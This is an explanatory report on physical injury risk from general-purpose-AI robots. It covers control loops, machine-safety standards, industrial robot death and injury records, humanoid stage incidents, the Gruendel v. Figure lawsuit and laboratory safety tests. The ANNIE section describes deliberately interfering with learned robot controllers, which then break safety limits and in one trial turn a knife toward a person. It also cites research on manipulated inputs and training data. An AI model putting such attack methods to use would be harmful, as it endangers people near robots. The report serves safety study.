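# Physical harm from robots run by general-purpose AI models in homes and workplaces

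## What generalist robots are and how machines are judged safe

A generalist robot is meant to do many tasks in many places with one learned controller. Its shape can vary. Some walk on two legs, some have wheels and two arms, and some are bolted to a bench. The controller is usually a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction in words and outputs robot movements. If a person says "put the mug on the shelf", the robot tries to do it, even though no engineer programmed it for that mug or shelf.

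Makers sell these robots to factories, warehouses and shops, and have started taking orders from households. Motors that can lift a crate can also strike a person or crush a hand against a table. A gripper carrying tea can spill it on someone, and a two-legged robot can fall on someone standing next to it. Safety assessment usually starts with a written description of what the machine is for and how it moves. The maker of a generalist robot cannot describe either completely, which causes much of the technical and legal difficulty.

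### One turn of the control loop

*Physical AI*, a survey of the field by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), describes robot control as a closed loop. Sensors take measurements, a model selects an action, a controller and motors carry it out, and the sensors measure the result.

Cameras photograph the counter, and sensors in the joints measure the arm's current position. The network receives these images and measurements together with the instruction. *10 Open Challenges Steering the Future of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Poria, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) represents the whole input as (O_t, L_t, S_t), where O_t is what the robot observes at time t, L_t is the instruction in words, and S_t is the earlier context.

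The network then outputs an action A_t, typically a small shift and rotation of the hand plus a command to open or close the gripper. It acquired this ability by imitation. People first demonstrated many tasks, often by steering the robots themselves, and training adjusted the network's parameters θ to maximise

E [ log π_θ (A_t | O_t, L_t, S_t) ],

which is the average log-probability that the network assigns to the movements the demonstrators really made. In plain words, the target is to do whatever the people in the recordings would have done next. Nothing in that expression refers to injury. Any caution in the robot's movements comes from caution in the demonstrations, unless the developers added something further.

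Developers get movement out of such a network in two ways. Discrete-action models divide each dimension of movement into bins, usually 256, and pick a bin the way a language model picks its next word. OpenVLA, an open model, uses the 256 least-used entries in a language model's vocabulary to represent these bins. This approach is easy to build but slow, and Poria and colleagues put it at three to five decisions per second. Continuous-action models generate a whole chunk of smooth movement at once. Prominent ones do this with a smaller network, called an "action expert", attached to the large one. Generating movement in chunks suits faster control but requires much more computing during training.

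None of this turns a motor yet. The requested positions go to a conventional controller on the robot itself, which runs far faster, on a scale that Ando, in *A Roadmap for Physical AI Foundation Models in Robotics*, puts between microseconds and tens of milliseconds. In a simple form it computes a torque τ for each joint:

τ = K_p (q_target − q) − K_d q̇

Here q is the joint's measured angle, q̇ is its speed, K_p is a stiffness setting and K_d is a damping setting. If someone's hand blocks the arm, the joint can't reach the target angle, q_target, so the motor keeps pushing until it receives a new target or a separate mechanism intervenes. The higher K_p is, the harder the motor pushes.

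Then new images come in and the loop starts again. At four decisions per second, a person's hand reaching at one metre per second moves 25 centimetres between decisions. Gao and colleagues point out that a good target can be out of date before the arm reaches it. Computing the next chunk while the arm executes the last one hides some of the delay, but then someone has to decide when new images should override a movement already under way. Ando, who works at Panasonic, would give every proposed action an expiry time, for example 500 milliseconds.

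Failures inside the loop can be hard to diagnose afterwards. Gao and colleagues give the example of a gripper that closes and misses the cup. The position estimate may have been out of date, the grasp unsuitable or the execution late, and the miss alone is not enough to tell which.

Running the loop also leaves the network's parameters unchanged. They change only when the developer installs new ones. Each movement depends on new images, however, so a robot with the same network can behave differently on Tuesday than it did on Monday because the kitchen looks different.

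### Programmed, replayed, teleoperated, autonomous

A conventional industrial arm repeats a programmed path. An engineer sets the points it passes through and the speeds between them, so anyone can look up where the gripper will be at any moment in the cycle. A safety engineer can also measure how far the arm reaches and how long it takes to stop.

Many of the humanoids that dance or box on stage replay trained motions. A controller trained to reproduce one routine keeps the robot balanced with small ankle corrections that vary from show to show, while the choreography stays the same. In teleoperation, a person controls the robot from a distance, looking through its cameras. That person makes the decisions, but with a narrow view and a delay in the connection. In autonomous control, a vision-language-action model (VLA) generates the robot's movements as it operates, without a preset path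 or a person steering.

Products mix these methods of control, and a viewer usually cannot tell from a video which one is in use. One example is NEO, a home humanoid from the Norwegian-American company 1X. Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, reported in July that NEO was due in American homes at the end of 2026, for $20,000 or $499 a month, and that at first it would not be fully autonomous and would rely on operators. Citing an interview in Wired, 钟 (2026) reports in *1X NEO机器人手部大升级* that engineers had pre-programmed or remotely controlled some of the movements in a video demonstrating NEO's hands. 1X plans for the AI to do the tasks it can and for a remote worker to do the rest.

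Digit, a two-legged warehouse robot from the American company Agility Robotics, is nearer the programmed end of the range. Agility's engineers map each site beforehand and set up each task as a workflow with a pick-up point, a drop-off point and a type of object. This makes Digit much more predictable than a robot that accepts any sentence as a command.

### Who uses them in late 2026

The available statistics count humanoids, which only partly overlap with robots run by general-purpose models, since a humanoid can run on replayed dances and a wheeled arm can run on a VLA model. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) puts shipments in the first half of the year above 22,000. Two Chinese firms, AGIBOT and Unitree, made about three quarters of them. The same analysts' third-quarter figures, reported in DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台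 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026), add more than 16,000, for a nine-month total of over 38,000, with shops, theme parks and public venues behind most of the growth.

Other sources give different totals for the same six months. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) gives about 19,100. The market research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000, according to Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026). A Chinese industry committee claimed more than 40,000 from China alone, according to Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026). The counts probably use different definitions of what a humanoid is and when it has shipped. These totals are reliable to within a factor of two at best.

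What the robots do matters more here than how many there are. In Counterpoint Research's breakdown, entertainment, performance, data production and research still account for more than 60% of shipments. Service and guidance, such as greeting customers or fetching items in an unstaffed pharmacy, account for roughly 19%, manufacturing for 13%, and warehousing and logistics for 5%. Factories and warehouses would therefore have received about 4,000 robots in six months. TechNode's figures put over 70% in industrial and commercial use, which is hard to reconcile with Counterpoint's unless "commercial" includes robots rented for parties. Counterpoint's breakdown looks more accurate, since IDC (2026) found a similar pattern for the year before. Of more than 18,000 humanoids shipped in 2025, over 85% went into performances, education, data collection and guided tours.

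A shipped robot may also sit unused. Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, estimates that customers installed about 20,000 humanoids worldwide last year but that only a few thousand actually work, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026). This is one insider's guess, but the accounts of Agility, which has one of the longest commercial records in the business, also suggest limited use. The ledger reports that Agility's filing shows $174,362 of revenue for the first half of 2026, and that its flagship customer has three robots. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) lists nine customer facilities in total, including sites of Schaeffler, GXO and Toyota's Canadian factories, and more than 65,000 hours of operation.

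Those hours equal only about 32 years of one full-time employee's work. Every Digit model before the one Agility unveiled in September 2026 had to operate behind physical barriers, so the hours include very little time when robots and people shared a workspace.

None of these counts records how much of the work is autonomous. The better-documented cases are narrow, repeated jobs. Humanoid.guide's *Humanoid deployments in 2026 favor Figure and Agility* reports that Figure 02, a humanoid from the American company Figure, placed metal parts into welding fixtures at a BMW plant in ten-hour shifts. Each cycle took 84 seconds and, by Figure's own account, more than 99% of placements were correct. A ten-hour shift holds about 430 cycles, so an error rate just under 1% would still allow around four bad cycles a day. New Market Pitch's *Humanoid Real-Work Evidence Tracker* lists a trial in March 2026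 in which two Xiaomi robots fitted nuts on a car assembly line autonomously for three hours and succeeded 90.2% of the time. Success rates don't measure injuries, since an error such as a dropped nut hurts nobody. But these errors occurred in single tasks at fixed stations with the same parts arriving every time, which are about the easiest real-world conditions for a learned controller.

### How engineers judge a machine safe

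The classical method of judging machine safety is older than these robots. Its international form is ISO 12100, a general machinery standard that engineers use for presses, lathes and robot arms.

Risk assessment starts with the limits of the machine: who will use it, for what, where and for how long. The maker describes the intended use in the instructions and also has to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning unintended but predictable behavior such as reaching past a guard to free a jammed box. The engineer then lists the hazards in every phase of the machine's life, including cleaning and repair, and estimates how severe and how probable the harm from each could be. The probability depends on how often people are exposed, how likely the dangerous event is, and whether a person could get out of the way in time. If the risk is too high, the engineer reduces it and repeats the assessment,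 because a new guard can create a new hazard.

Engineers must reduce a machine's risks in a fixed order. For an arm that stacks boxes, the engineer first changes the design, for example by making the arm lighter, lowering its top speed and removing gaps that could trap a finger. The engineer then guards against the remaining danger with a fence, or with a light curtain that stops the arm when somebody breaks the beam (performance levels, covered later, define how reliably it has to do so). Warnings, training and instructions deal with whatever risk is left. The order depends on how easily people's behavior can defeat each measure. A lower top speed reduces the danger whatever people do, but a fence stops working when someone props the gate open, and a sign doesn't help a worker who has stopped noticing it.

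A fence that is strong enough and out of the robot's reach also keeps people outside safe whatever movements a VLA makes, which is why the older Digits worked behind one. But a living room has no space for such a barrier, and Daniel Diez, Agility's chief business officer, told the reporter that customers will not accept them for long because a warehouse with 150 robots cannot build a plexiglass box around each one.

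### The mug again

When we apply the method to a home robot told to "bring me the mug from the kitchen", it seems clear enough that the intended use is fetching small objects. The hazards are that the arm bumps into someone or the robot trips over the cat.

That holds for an empty mug. If the mug is full of boiling water, the worst outcome is a scald, and a serious one if a toddler is sitting along the route. The robot may use the same path, speed and grip in both cases. The danger depends on what the mug contains and who is on the floor, so an engineer who knows everything about the arm still cannot assign a severity or a probability. This is a semantic hazard, meaning one that depends on what an object or situation is, and Ando argues that the existing robot and functional-safety standards do not solve such hazards by themselves. Assessing each case separately does not work either, because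 fifty household objects, ten things to do with each and twenty places to do it already make 10,000 combinations, without accounting for who is in the room.

The maker could exclude hot liquids in the manual, but the robot accepts any sentence as a command, and an owner asking it for tea is among the easiest kinds of misuse to foresee. The exclusion is then only a warning, the weakest measure on the list. The maker could instead have the robot refuse to carry hot drinks, but that protection depends on the network recognising steam or a recently boiled kettle in a kitchen it has never seen. Poria and colleagues describe VLAs as often brittle in surroundings that differ from their training data, so a refusal rate measured in a test kitchen may not hold in the customer's. The maker could also build a robot too weak to lift a full mug, which would be safer but would sell badly.

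Shops sell kitchen knives and ladders without anyone listing every use, so it is fair to ask why robots need such a list. The difference is that a person holding a knife chooses each movement and sees the child, while a robot's owner supplies seven words and the maker's network chooses the movements. A maker can also define the use by physical limits instead of tasks, such as a maximum weight, a maximum speed, and operation only indoors on level floors. These limits are sensible and cover much of the danger from impact and crushing, but the tea can still scald someone when the robot stays within them.

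Whether a maker has to go through any of this, and who checks, depends on four things that people often confuse. A standard is a technical text agreed on by experts, and following it is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. Binding law sets requirements that a maker must meet to sell the product or an employer must meet to use it, and violations can lead to fines, recalls or bans. A certificate is an examining body's statement that a particular version of a product met a particular standard or legal requirement. Liability determines who pays after somebody is hurt, and a maker can be found liable even if its product has every certificate.

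## What the injury record shows

Robots have killed and injured people for almost fifty years, and nearly all the evidence comes from industrial arms in factories. Those arms repeat programmed paths, so their accidents are little help in estimating how often a robot run by a vision-language-action (VLA) model will make a dangerous movement. These accidents are still the best guide to how people get hurt around strong machines. Humanoid accidents are much newer, and most of the evidence about them comes from phone videos and one lawsuit.

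### Deaths around industrial robots

In 1979 a robot arm that fetched parts at an American car plant struck and killed a worker. The robot kept working, and nobody found him for 30 minutes. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, identifies this as the first robot-related death in the country. Layne, who works at the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, the US government's workplace safety research institute, counted 41 robot-related deaths at work from 1992 to 2017.

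Layne found these deaths by searching the written descriptions in a federal census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot", "driverless" and "exoskeleton", then reading each match to check that a robot was involved. The deaths averaged about 1.6 a year, with 19 in the first half of the period and 22 in the second. Over roughly the same time, the number of industrial robots installed worldwide each year rose from about 50,000 to about 400,000. The risk per robot therefore probably fell, although this compares American deaths with global installations.

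Maintenance was under way in 24 of the 41 cases. Seventeen descriptions include the specific job, and in 12 of them the victim was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. In 32 cases the robot hit or caught the person while moving under its own power. Thirty-four of the robots were fixed in place, and 32 of the deaths happened in manufacturing.

Safety specialists often describe the typical victim as a technician inside the robot's cage. Layne's data support the claim that victims were technicians better than the claim that they were inside a cage, since only ten descriptions mention a cell, cage or light curtain. But the descriptions are short and may leave out safeguards that were present. Maintenance appears in the descriptions of 8 of the 19 earlier deaths and 16 of the 22 later ones, but more detailed records could explain much of this rise. The census allowed much longer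 descriptions from 2011 onwards, and the later ones are also far more likely to name the type of robot.

NIOSH investigated a few deaths in detail. Its first case, in 1984, involved a hydraulic robot that moved parts from a die-casting machine to a trimmer. Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin (1986), in *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee*, called it the first publicly documented robot death in the United States. It came five years after the death at the car plant. According to *Novel Robotic Arm Working-Area AI Protection System*, the operator had 15 years of die-casting experience and had received a week of robotics training three weeks earlier. He went into the cell without shutting off the power, and the back end of the robot pinned him against a steel safety bar.

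Layne summarises three later investigations. In one, somebody accidentally tripped a light sensor and a robotic platform struck the victim. In another, a worker had climbed on top of a robot to look for maintenance tools when the injection moulding machine started its next cycle. The third victim was pulling debris from a driverless forklift when it restarted and crushed them.

All four robots still had power. The standard precaution is lockout, in which a worker disconnects the machine's energy supply and padlocks the switch so that neither a person nor an automatic cycle can restart it. Lockout works well when people use it, but it takes time, so a worker who has to clear several jams in a shift has a reason to skip it.

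This is relevant to robots in homes because owners will clear jams and wipe sensors when a robot gets stuck. A factory can train technicians to lock the machine out and discipline those who don't, but someone at home who tugs a sleeve out of a gripper will probably do it with the robot still on.

Press accounts sometimes give a higher death toll. Occupational Health & Safety's *NIOSH Creates Robotics Research Center* (2017) reports that NIOSH researchers had identified 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015, which is 20 more than Layne found over a period two years longer. The counts most likely differ because researchers disagree about what counts as a robot. The American injury coding system has no separate code for robots (a surgical robot shares one with other medical machinery), so researchers have to search the records for keywords and then judge which cases to include. Layne's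 count is the better one to cite because its method is public, but a broader definition of a robot could reasonably produce a larger number.

### Injuries people survive

American employers must notify the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) when an employee is hospitalized or loses a body part or an eye in a workplace accident. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders et al., 2024) identified 77 robot accidents in these reports from 2015 to 2022.

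Fixed robots accounted for 54 of the accidents and 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots accounted for 23 accidents and 27 injuries, mainly broken legs and feet. The injuries probably differ because a fixed arm catches hands that reach into its work, while a vehicle hits whatever is at floor level. A humanoid that walks and grips things could cause both kinds of injury. Sanders and colleagues recommend guards and collision-avoidance systems that can detect individual extremities, because a sensor that reliably detects a torso may miss a finger.

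A much larger set of cases comes from insurance. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) identified 1,076 claims involving a robot, after three reviewers read each of 2,399 claims with keywords that suggested a robot was involved. About 85% were "medical-only" claims, meaning that the worker needed treatment at most and missed no more than a week of work. The other 159 claims kept people off work for eight days or longer and made up 91% of the $8.3 million total cost. They averaged roughly $48,000 each, compared with less than $1,000 for the medical-only claims.

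The claims include injuries other than being hit by a robot. About a fifth of the claims were for overexertion, such as a strained back from lifting robot parts or loading the machine. Contact with objects and equipment made up 58%.

Robots designed to share space with people probably did not cause most of the injuries in the Ohio claims, although about three quarters of the claims involved robot arms in "collaborative applications". Suresh and colleagues' category covers assembly, material handling, inspection and welding, which conventional robots also do, and the claims go back to 2001, when hardly anybody sold robots for collaborative work. The reviewers also had only one to three sentences of information about each claim.

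Yearly claims fell 51% over the two decades, and safer workplaces may well be part of the reason. But claims could also have fallen because fewer people worked near robots or because companies left the state fund. The fund insures only about two thirds of Ohio's workers, and some employers can choose to insure themselves. Without knowing how many hours people spent near robots, it's hard to say how much safer workplaces contributed.

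The totals also depend heavily on how severe an injury must be to be recorded. Ohio's fund alone received about 54 robot claims a year, eight of them serious, while Sanders and colleagues found fewer than ten accidents a year in the entire country. Both figures can be right, because a broken wrist can keep someone at home for two weeks without a night in hospital. In South Korea, *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counts 369 accidents that injured operators between 2009 and 2019, or about 34 a year, and 355 of them happened in manufacturing. A ranking of countries by such numbers would mostly reflect how each country records injuries.

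None of these datasets runs past 2022, and few if any of the robots in them would have used a VLA. Layne says most of the deaths appeared to involve traditional industrial robots. Evidence about anything resembling a generalist robot has to come from other sources.

### Humanoids in public

With humanoids, the evidence usually starts with somebody filming. These are some of the best-known cases from February 2025 to August 2026.

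| Date | Place | Robot | Who controlled it, and how | Injury and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Festival in Tianjin | Unitree H1 | Stage performance; control method not established | Lurched towards spectators behind a barrier; staff pulled it back; no reported injury |
| May 2025 | Indoor test, site not established | Unitree H1 | Developers' test, with the robot hanging from a small crane; controller not established | Thrashed its arms and legs near two people; no reported injury |
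| December 2025 | Site not established | Unitree G1 | A man in a motion-capture suit, whose movements the robot copied | Kicked the man in the groin |
| 31 January 2026 | Public demonstration in Shenzhen | XPeng Iron | Walking demonstration; controller not established | Fell forward on stage; staff carried it off; no reported injury |
| 3 February 2026 | Shopping mall in Chengdu | Maker not disclosed | Demonstration; control method not established | Collided with an elderly spectator, who went to hospital; organisers stopped the show |
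| 1 June 2026 | Amusement park in Urumqi | Probably a Unitree G1 | Martial-arts performance; control method not established | Kicked a boy in the abdomen; no serious injury |
| August 2026 | Science museum in Xiangyang | Unitree humanoid | Martial-arts demonstration; control method not established | Kicked a five-year-old girl in the face; she lost four teeth; family settled with the museum's operator |

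None of these accounts contains evidence that a VLA was in control. In most cases, a trained routine or a remote trigger is more likely. A show needs the same kick at the same moment in the music, which a replayed routine can provide. The explanation is clearest in the December 2025 case, where the robot was copying its operator's movements and he kicked while standing within its reach.

Accounts of the Chengdu collision disagree about what went wrong. Asia Business Daily's *Falling and Colliding*, drawing on the Korean news agency Yonhap, quotes witnesses who said that the elderly person collided with the approaching robot while trying to get out of its way. The robot may have been following its route exactly. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Demonstrations in China Lead to Injury and Safety Concerns* instead attributes the collision to a malfunction. That entry is labelled "AI generated" and comes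 from an incident monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The witnesses' version is more specific, and it points to the more ordinary problem of a robot and a crowd using the same floor.

The Urumqi kick is better documented, with five reports collected in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536*. The robot was doing martial-arts moves close to children, apparently without clear barriers, when it kicked the boy in the stomach. According to the entry, nobody has established the exact cause, and the robot was likely a G1. NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral* adds that the boy's mother complained about the staff's slow reaction.

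NDTV also describes a school sports day in Xinjiang the month before, where a robot tripped seconds into its performance, fell, and then began throwing kung-fu kicks while the human performers backed away. NDTV says the crowd had confused the robot, but the article gives no evidence that the robot was monitoring the crowd. A robot that continued its routine after a fall would look much the same.

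The worst injury in the table is one of the least well documented. The details from Xiangyang come from OECD's *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China*, another machine-written summary. It gives the girl's age, the museum, the four lost teeth and the settlement, and attributes the injury to the robot's "autonomous or semi-autonomous behavior" without evidence for either. Local news would report the injury and the settlement, so the summary is probably right about those, but the remark about autonomy looks like a guess.

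These kicks were therefore not failures of general-purpose AI, but they do show how badly the machines can hurt people. A leg that can knock out a child's teeth during a show is just as strong when a VLA controls the robot. Injuries from a fixed routine are fairly easy to prevent, because the organiser can measure how far the robot kicks and keep people out of range, but a robot that hands someone a cup has to come within reach of them.

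After its robot Iron fell, XPeng said it had completed its normal walk several times and fallen only once, according to Asia Business Daily. That may be a fair defence for a robot on an empty stage, but it would be a poor one in a nursery, where a single fall could injure a child.

### Gruendel v. Figure AI

The most detailed claims about a robot built for general-purpose work come from a lawsuit over a firing. Robert Gruendel was the principal robotic safety engineer at Figure, the American company whose Figure 02 humanoid worked at the BMW plant. On 21 November 2025 he sued in the federal court for the Northern District of California, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). What follows is his account unless noted otherwise, and Figure denies it.

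Gruendel had more than 20 years of experience in robot safety, some of it at Amazon, when he started at Figure in October 2024. According to Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* (2025), a robotics blogger's account of the complaint, Gruendel found no proper safety procedures, no incident-reporting system and no process for assessing risks, and raised this immediately. His safety meetings with the chief executive, Brett Adcock, went from weekly to fortnightly, then monthly, then quarterly.

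In 2025 Gruendel ran impact tests on Figure 02. Landymore's *Whistleblower Says He Was Fired for Warning Execs* quotes the complaint, which describes a robot moving at "super-human speed" and hitting with a force "twenty times higher than the threshold of pain". Gruendel estimated that the force was more than twice what it takes to fracture an adult's skull.

These figures are plausible but hard to interpret. Pain thresholds vary a lot across the body, and published contact limits vary with them, so "twenty times" means little without the body part, the force in newtons and the robot's movement. News accounts of the complaint include none of these. Industrial robots are also normally very strong, and companies manage the risk by keeping people away from them. The allegation becomes serious when combined with another that Kalil reports, that employees stood close to the robots without the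 required barriers, training or reliable emergency stops.

Gruendel also describes two near misses. In one, a malfunctioning robot narrowly missed an employee when it punched a refrigerator, leaving a gash a quarter of an inch (about 6 mm) deep in the stainless-steel door. In the other, a robot came within two feet of kicking someone in the head.

The refrigerator incident is the most likely of these incidents to have involved a VLA, since Figure's robots run on Helix, the company's own model. But the accounts describe only a "malfunction". Without Figure's logs, we can't tell whether the cause was a bad output from Helix or something else, such as a failed sensor or a mistake in unrelated test software.

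Adcock wanted to know what putting robots into homes would require, so Gruendel wrote a detailed safety plan. The company asked him to present it to two prospective investors, and both later invested. He says that Kyle Edelberg, the chief engineer, then gutted the plan in the same month that Figure closed the funding round, which valued the company at $39 billion. Newsio (2025), which carries CNBC's report on the case, quotes the complaint as saying that the change "could be interpreted as fraudulent".

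He also alleges that Figure stopped trying to certify the emergency stop, and that it removed a physical safety feature because Edelberg disliked how it looked. He says some employees brought their safety worries directly to him instead of using the anonymous survey he had set up.

Figure fired Gruendel on 2 September 2025, days after his most detailed written warnings. DDG's *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), an analysis by a French law firm, sets out his three claims. Two rest on the California Labor Code. Section 1102.5 bars employers from retaliating against people who disclose what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law, and section 98.6 protects employees who complain internally about working conditions. Section 98.6 also helps Gruendel because the court presumes retaliation if an employer fires someone within 90 days of such a complaint,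 unless the employer shows otherwise. The third claim is wrongful termination in violation of public policy. He wants lost pay, damages for harm to his career, statutory penalties, punitive damages and a jury trial.

Figure's spokesperson told CNBC that the company had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and that his allegations were "falsehoods that Figure will thoroughly discredit in court". Gruendel says he was told at the time that the reason was a "change in business direction", and that five weeks before his dismissal he had received a raise and a review praising his "continued growth and impact". If those documents exist, Figure will have to explain them. Its lawyers may point to a LinkedIn post from 30 June 2025 in which Gruendel praised the company's "safety-forward approach", but that post was mainly about the battery, so it is weak evidence against his complaint about impact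 forces and emergency stops.

Even a verdict might not reveal how dangerous the robot was. Section 1102.5 requires Gruendel to have reasonably believed that the company was breaking the law, so he could win without proving that Figure 02 would fracture a skull. He could also lose because the jury accepted Figure's account of his performance, whatever the tests had found. And the tests were on Figure 02, which Figure has since replaced with Figure 03, which has a softer exterior.

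The suit was still pending in March 2026, according to AllMind AI's *Meet Figure AI*, an automated summary of a CNBC profile of the company. Its status since then is unconfirmed. The claims about the impact figures, the refrigerator and the altered plan remain allegations, but they are detailed enough that documents could confirm or refute most of them.

### What nobody has counted

Nobody can calculate an injury rate for humanoids, because no totals exist for injuries or hours of use. Shipment totals are a poor substitute for hours, because many of the robots sit unused and a stage robot may perform for only a few minutes a day. Seven incidents in nineteen months could mean that these robots are very safe or very dangerous, depending on how long they spent within reach of people.

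Hours without an accident are also weaker evidence than they sound. Suppose a fleet has worked beside people for T hours and never seriously injured anyone. If serious injuries happen at random at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none is

e^(−λT).

That chance stays above 5% for any λ up to about 3/T, so the data cannot rule out rates that high at 95% confidence. Agility reports a total of 65,000 hours for its Digit robots, which can serve as T only for illustration because nearly all of those hours were behind barriers. If no serious injuries occurred in 65,000 hours, the true rate could still be as high as about 4.6 per 100,000 hours. At that rate, a robot working 2,000 hours a year would seriously injure someone about every eleven years on average, and a warehouse with 100 of them would have about nine serious injuries a year.

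The record also overrepresents accidents that happen where people are filming. Most humanoid robots are shipped for performances, research and data production, and audiences often film performances. This is part of the reason so many known accidents involve kicks on stage. If a home robot scalded its owner, no audience would be there to film it. Dramatic videos also spread more widely, so people around the world see a thrashing robot that hurts nobody, while a crushed finger in a warehouse may be recorded only in an insurance file.

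Near misses are even harder to find. The refrigerator door incident became public because Gruendel lost his job and sued. If he had stayed, it would probably have remained inside the company. He alleges that Figure had no formal system for recording near misses. If he is right, the company itself might not have kept a record of the incident. Other makers' near misses are no easier for outsiders to see, though these events could warn engineers before somebody gets hurt.

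Incident databases draw on press reports, so they have the same gaps and sometimes add mistakes. The OECD monitor's entry *Lawsuit Alleges Figure AI's Humanoid Robots Pose Lethal Safety Risks* (2025) is dated 18 November, three days before Gruendel filed the suit. Its entry on the Xiangyang kick classifies the robot's task as reasoning and planning, and its Chengdu entry mentions object detection, but the accounts of those accidents don't establish that either robot was doing these things. Counting "AI incidents" by these labels could therefore attribute several accidents to machine reasoning when they may have resulted from where the spectators were placed. The AI Incident Database is more careful. It has human editors and puts "alleged" before company names, but its entry on the Urumqi robot lists both motion control and teleoperation systems as possibly involved, which leaves open the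 main question of what was controlling the robot.

Official reporting would help, but the US system covers injuries to employees, so it misses a child hurt at a show or a guest hurt in a living room. No US reporting duty applies specifically to robots run by general-purpose models. Even when a worker is hurt, the short descriptions that Layne, Sanders and Suresh used often leave out basic facts about the robot. To distinguish a VLA's mistake from a prerecorded kick or an operator's error, investigators would need to know which controller was running, its software version and whether a person was operating the robot.

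## How a learned controller can hurt someone

None of the known accidents clearly involved a vision-language-action (VLA) model, so the evidence on how these models could hurt someone comes from laboratory tests, most of them in simulators. Simulators let researchers repeat dangerous collisions without injuring anyone, but they contain only the people, objects and accidents that their developers thought to include.

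### What counts as a dangerous movement

A robot that drops a sponge has failed at its task but hasn't endangered anybody. In *ANNIE*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) object that many studies treat any malfunction as a safety problem. They propose a narrower definition based on ISO/TS 15066, the technical specification for industrial robots that work next to people, and sort safety violations into three classes.

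In a critical violation, a robot holding a dangerous tool comes too close to a person. To avoid one, it has to keep

‖x_hand − x_person‖ > T_critical,

where x_hand is the position of the robot's hand, x_person is the position of the person and T_critical is the minimum distance. The formula measures from the hand, so T_critical has to allow for the length of the blade. In a dangerous violation, the robot or the object it carries moves too fast near someone, or the gripper opens too early, for example while passing a cup of hot tea. In a risky violation, the robot hits something it should not touch, but nobody is within reach.

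Huang and colleagues built nine simulated tabletop scenes, three for each class, and ran two learned controllers 20 times in each while deliberately interfering with them. The arm broke the relevant limit in about 58% of runs overall, with rates from 10% to 100% depending on the scene and the controller. They also gave a real arm a knife and instructed it to cut an apple. In 4 of 10 trials, the arm turned the knife towards a nearby person and moved it closer to them.

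These are failure rates for a robot that someone has tampered with. The results of ten trials are also compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 12% and 74%, and the controllers were small, with 10 to 100 million parameters compared with OpenVLA's 7 billion. *ANNIE*'s main contribution is the definition. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) surveys the wider research on how manipulated inputs or training data can make robots dangerous, and on defences. A robot can also hurt someone when nobody is attacking it.

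### Seeing a person and not reacting

Conventional robots often have a separate program for detecting people. It outputs something like "person, 0.6 metres ahead", and an engineer can test the program on its own. End-to-end learned control doesn't need such an output. Li and colleagues describe the usual design, in which an image encoder turns each camera picture into a long list of numbers, a language model combines these with the instruction, and an action decoder converts the result into movement.

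The encoder has usually learned from huge numbers of internet images, so its output may well reflect that a small child is in the picture. But whether the arm slows down depends on whether the demonstrations linked a child's presence to slower movement, and a demonstrator working alone at a table provides no such examples.

Poria and colleagues point out that many VLAs don't use explicit depth information and instead infer distance from ordinary images, which makes them less sensitive to an object's size and distance. Most VLAs also lack a sense of touch, so they can detect a finger between the gripper and a carrot only by seeing it. Test scenes rarely include the reflections, lens flare and dust that affect real cameras.

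Google DeepMind's ASIMOV tests measure whether models recognise danger. For the 2025 version, described in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) turned American hospital injury reports into scenarios and asked general-purpose models about them. In one of the 319 written scenarios, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic chose the right type of injury from four options 92.3% of the time on average, compared with 25% for guessing.

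The models were less accurate with 287 short, computer-generated videos than with text. The gap was 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% for GPT-5, and smaller for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models also had to identify the last moment at which a robot could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by about 0.75 seconds on average, which is longer than the roughly 0.4 seconds a mug takes to fall from a kitchen counter to the floor. Smaller and faster models, which are easier to run on a robot, generally scored lower.

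These models only answered questions and did not move any robots. They are also more than a year old, and newer ones are probably better. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports significant gains in detecting people nearby and following safety instructions. The model plans a robot's task and leaves the movements to a VLA. In the reported tests, it halted a humanoid when a person was near and resumed work once the area was clear.

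The latest ASIMOV version, ASIMOV-Agentic, tests this kind of planner. It measures whether the planner refuses unsafe calls to a VLA, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when uncertain (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). This is closer to robot control than answering questions about videos, but a planner could pass every item and still give a harmless-looking job to a VLA that swings the robot's elbow into someone.

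### A kitchen with somebody in it

A VLA outputs a movement for any image, including one unlike anything in its training data. Nothing in the imitation objective makes it stop when a scene is unfamiliar. Errors also build up over a task. A slightly wrong movement leaves the arm in a position that never occurred in the demonstrations, so the next prediction is less reliable and may take the arm further off course. Skilled demonstrators seldom get into such positions, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover.

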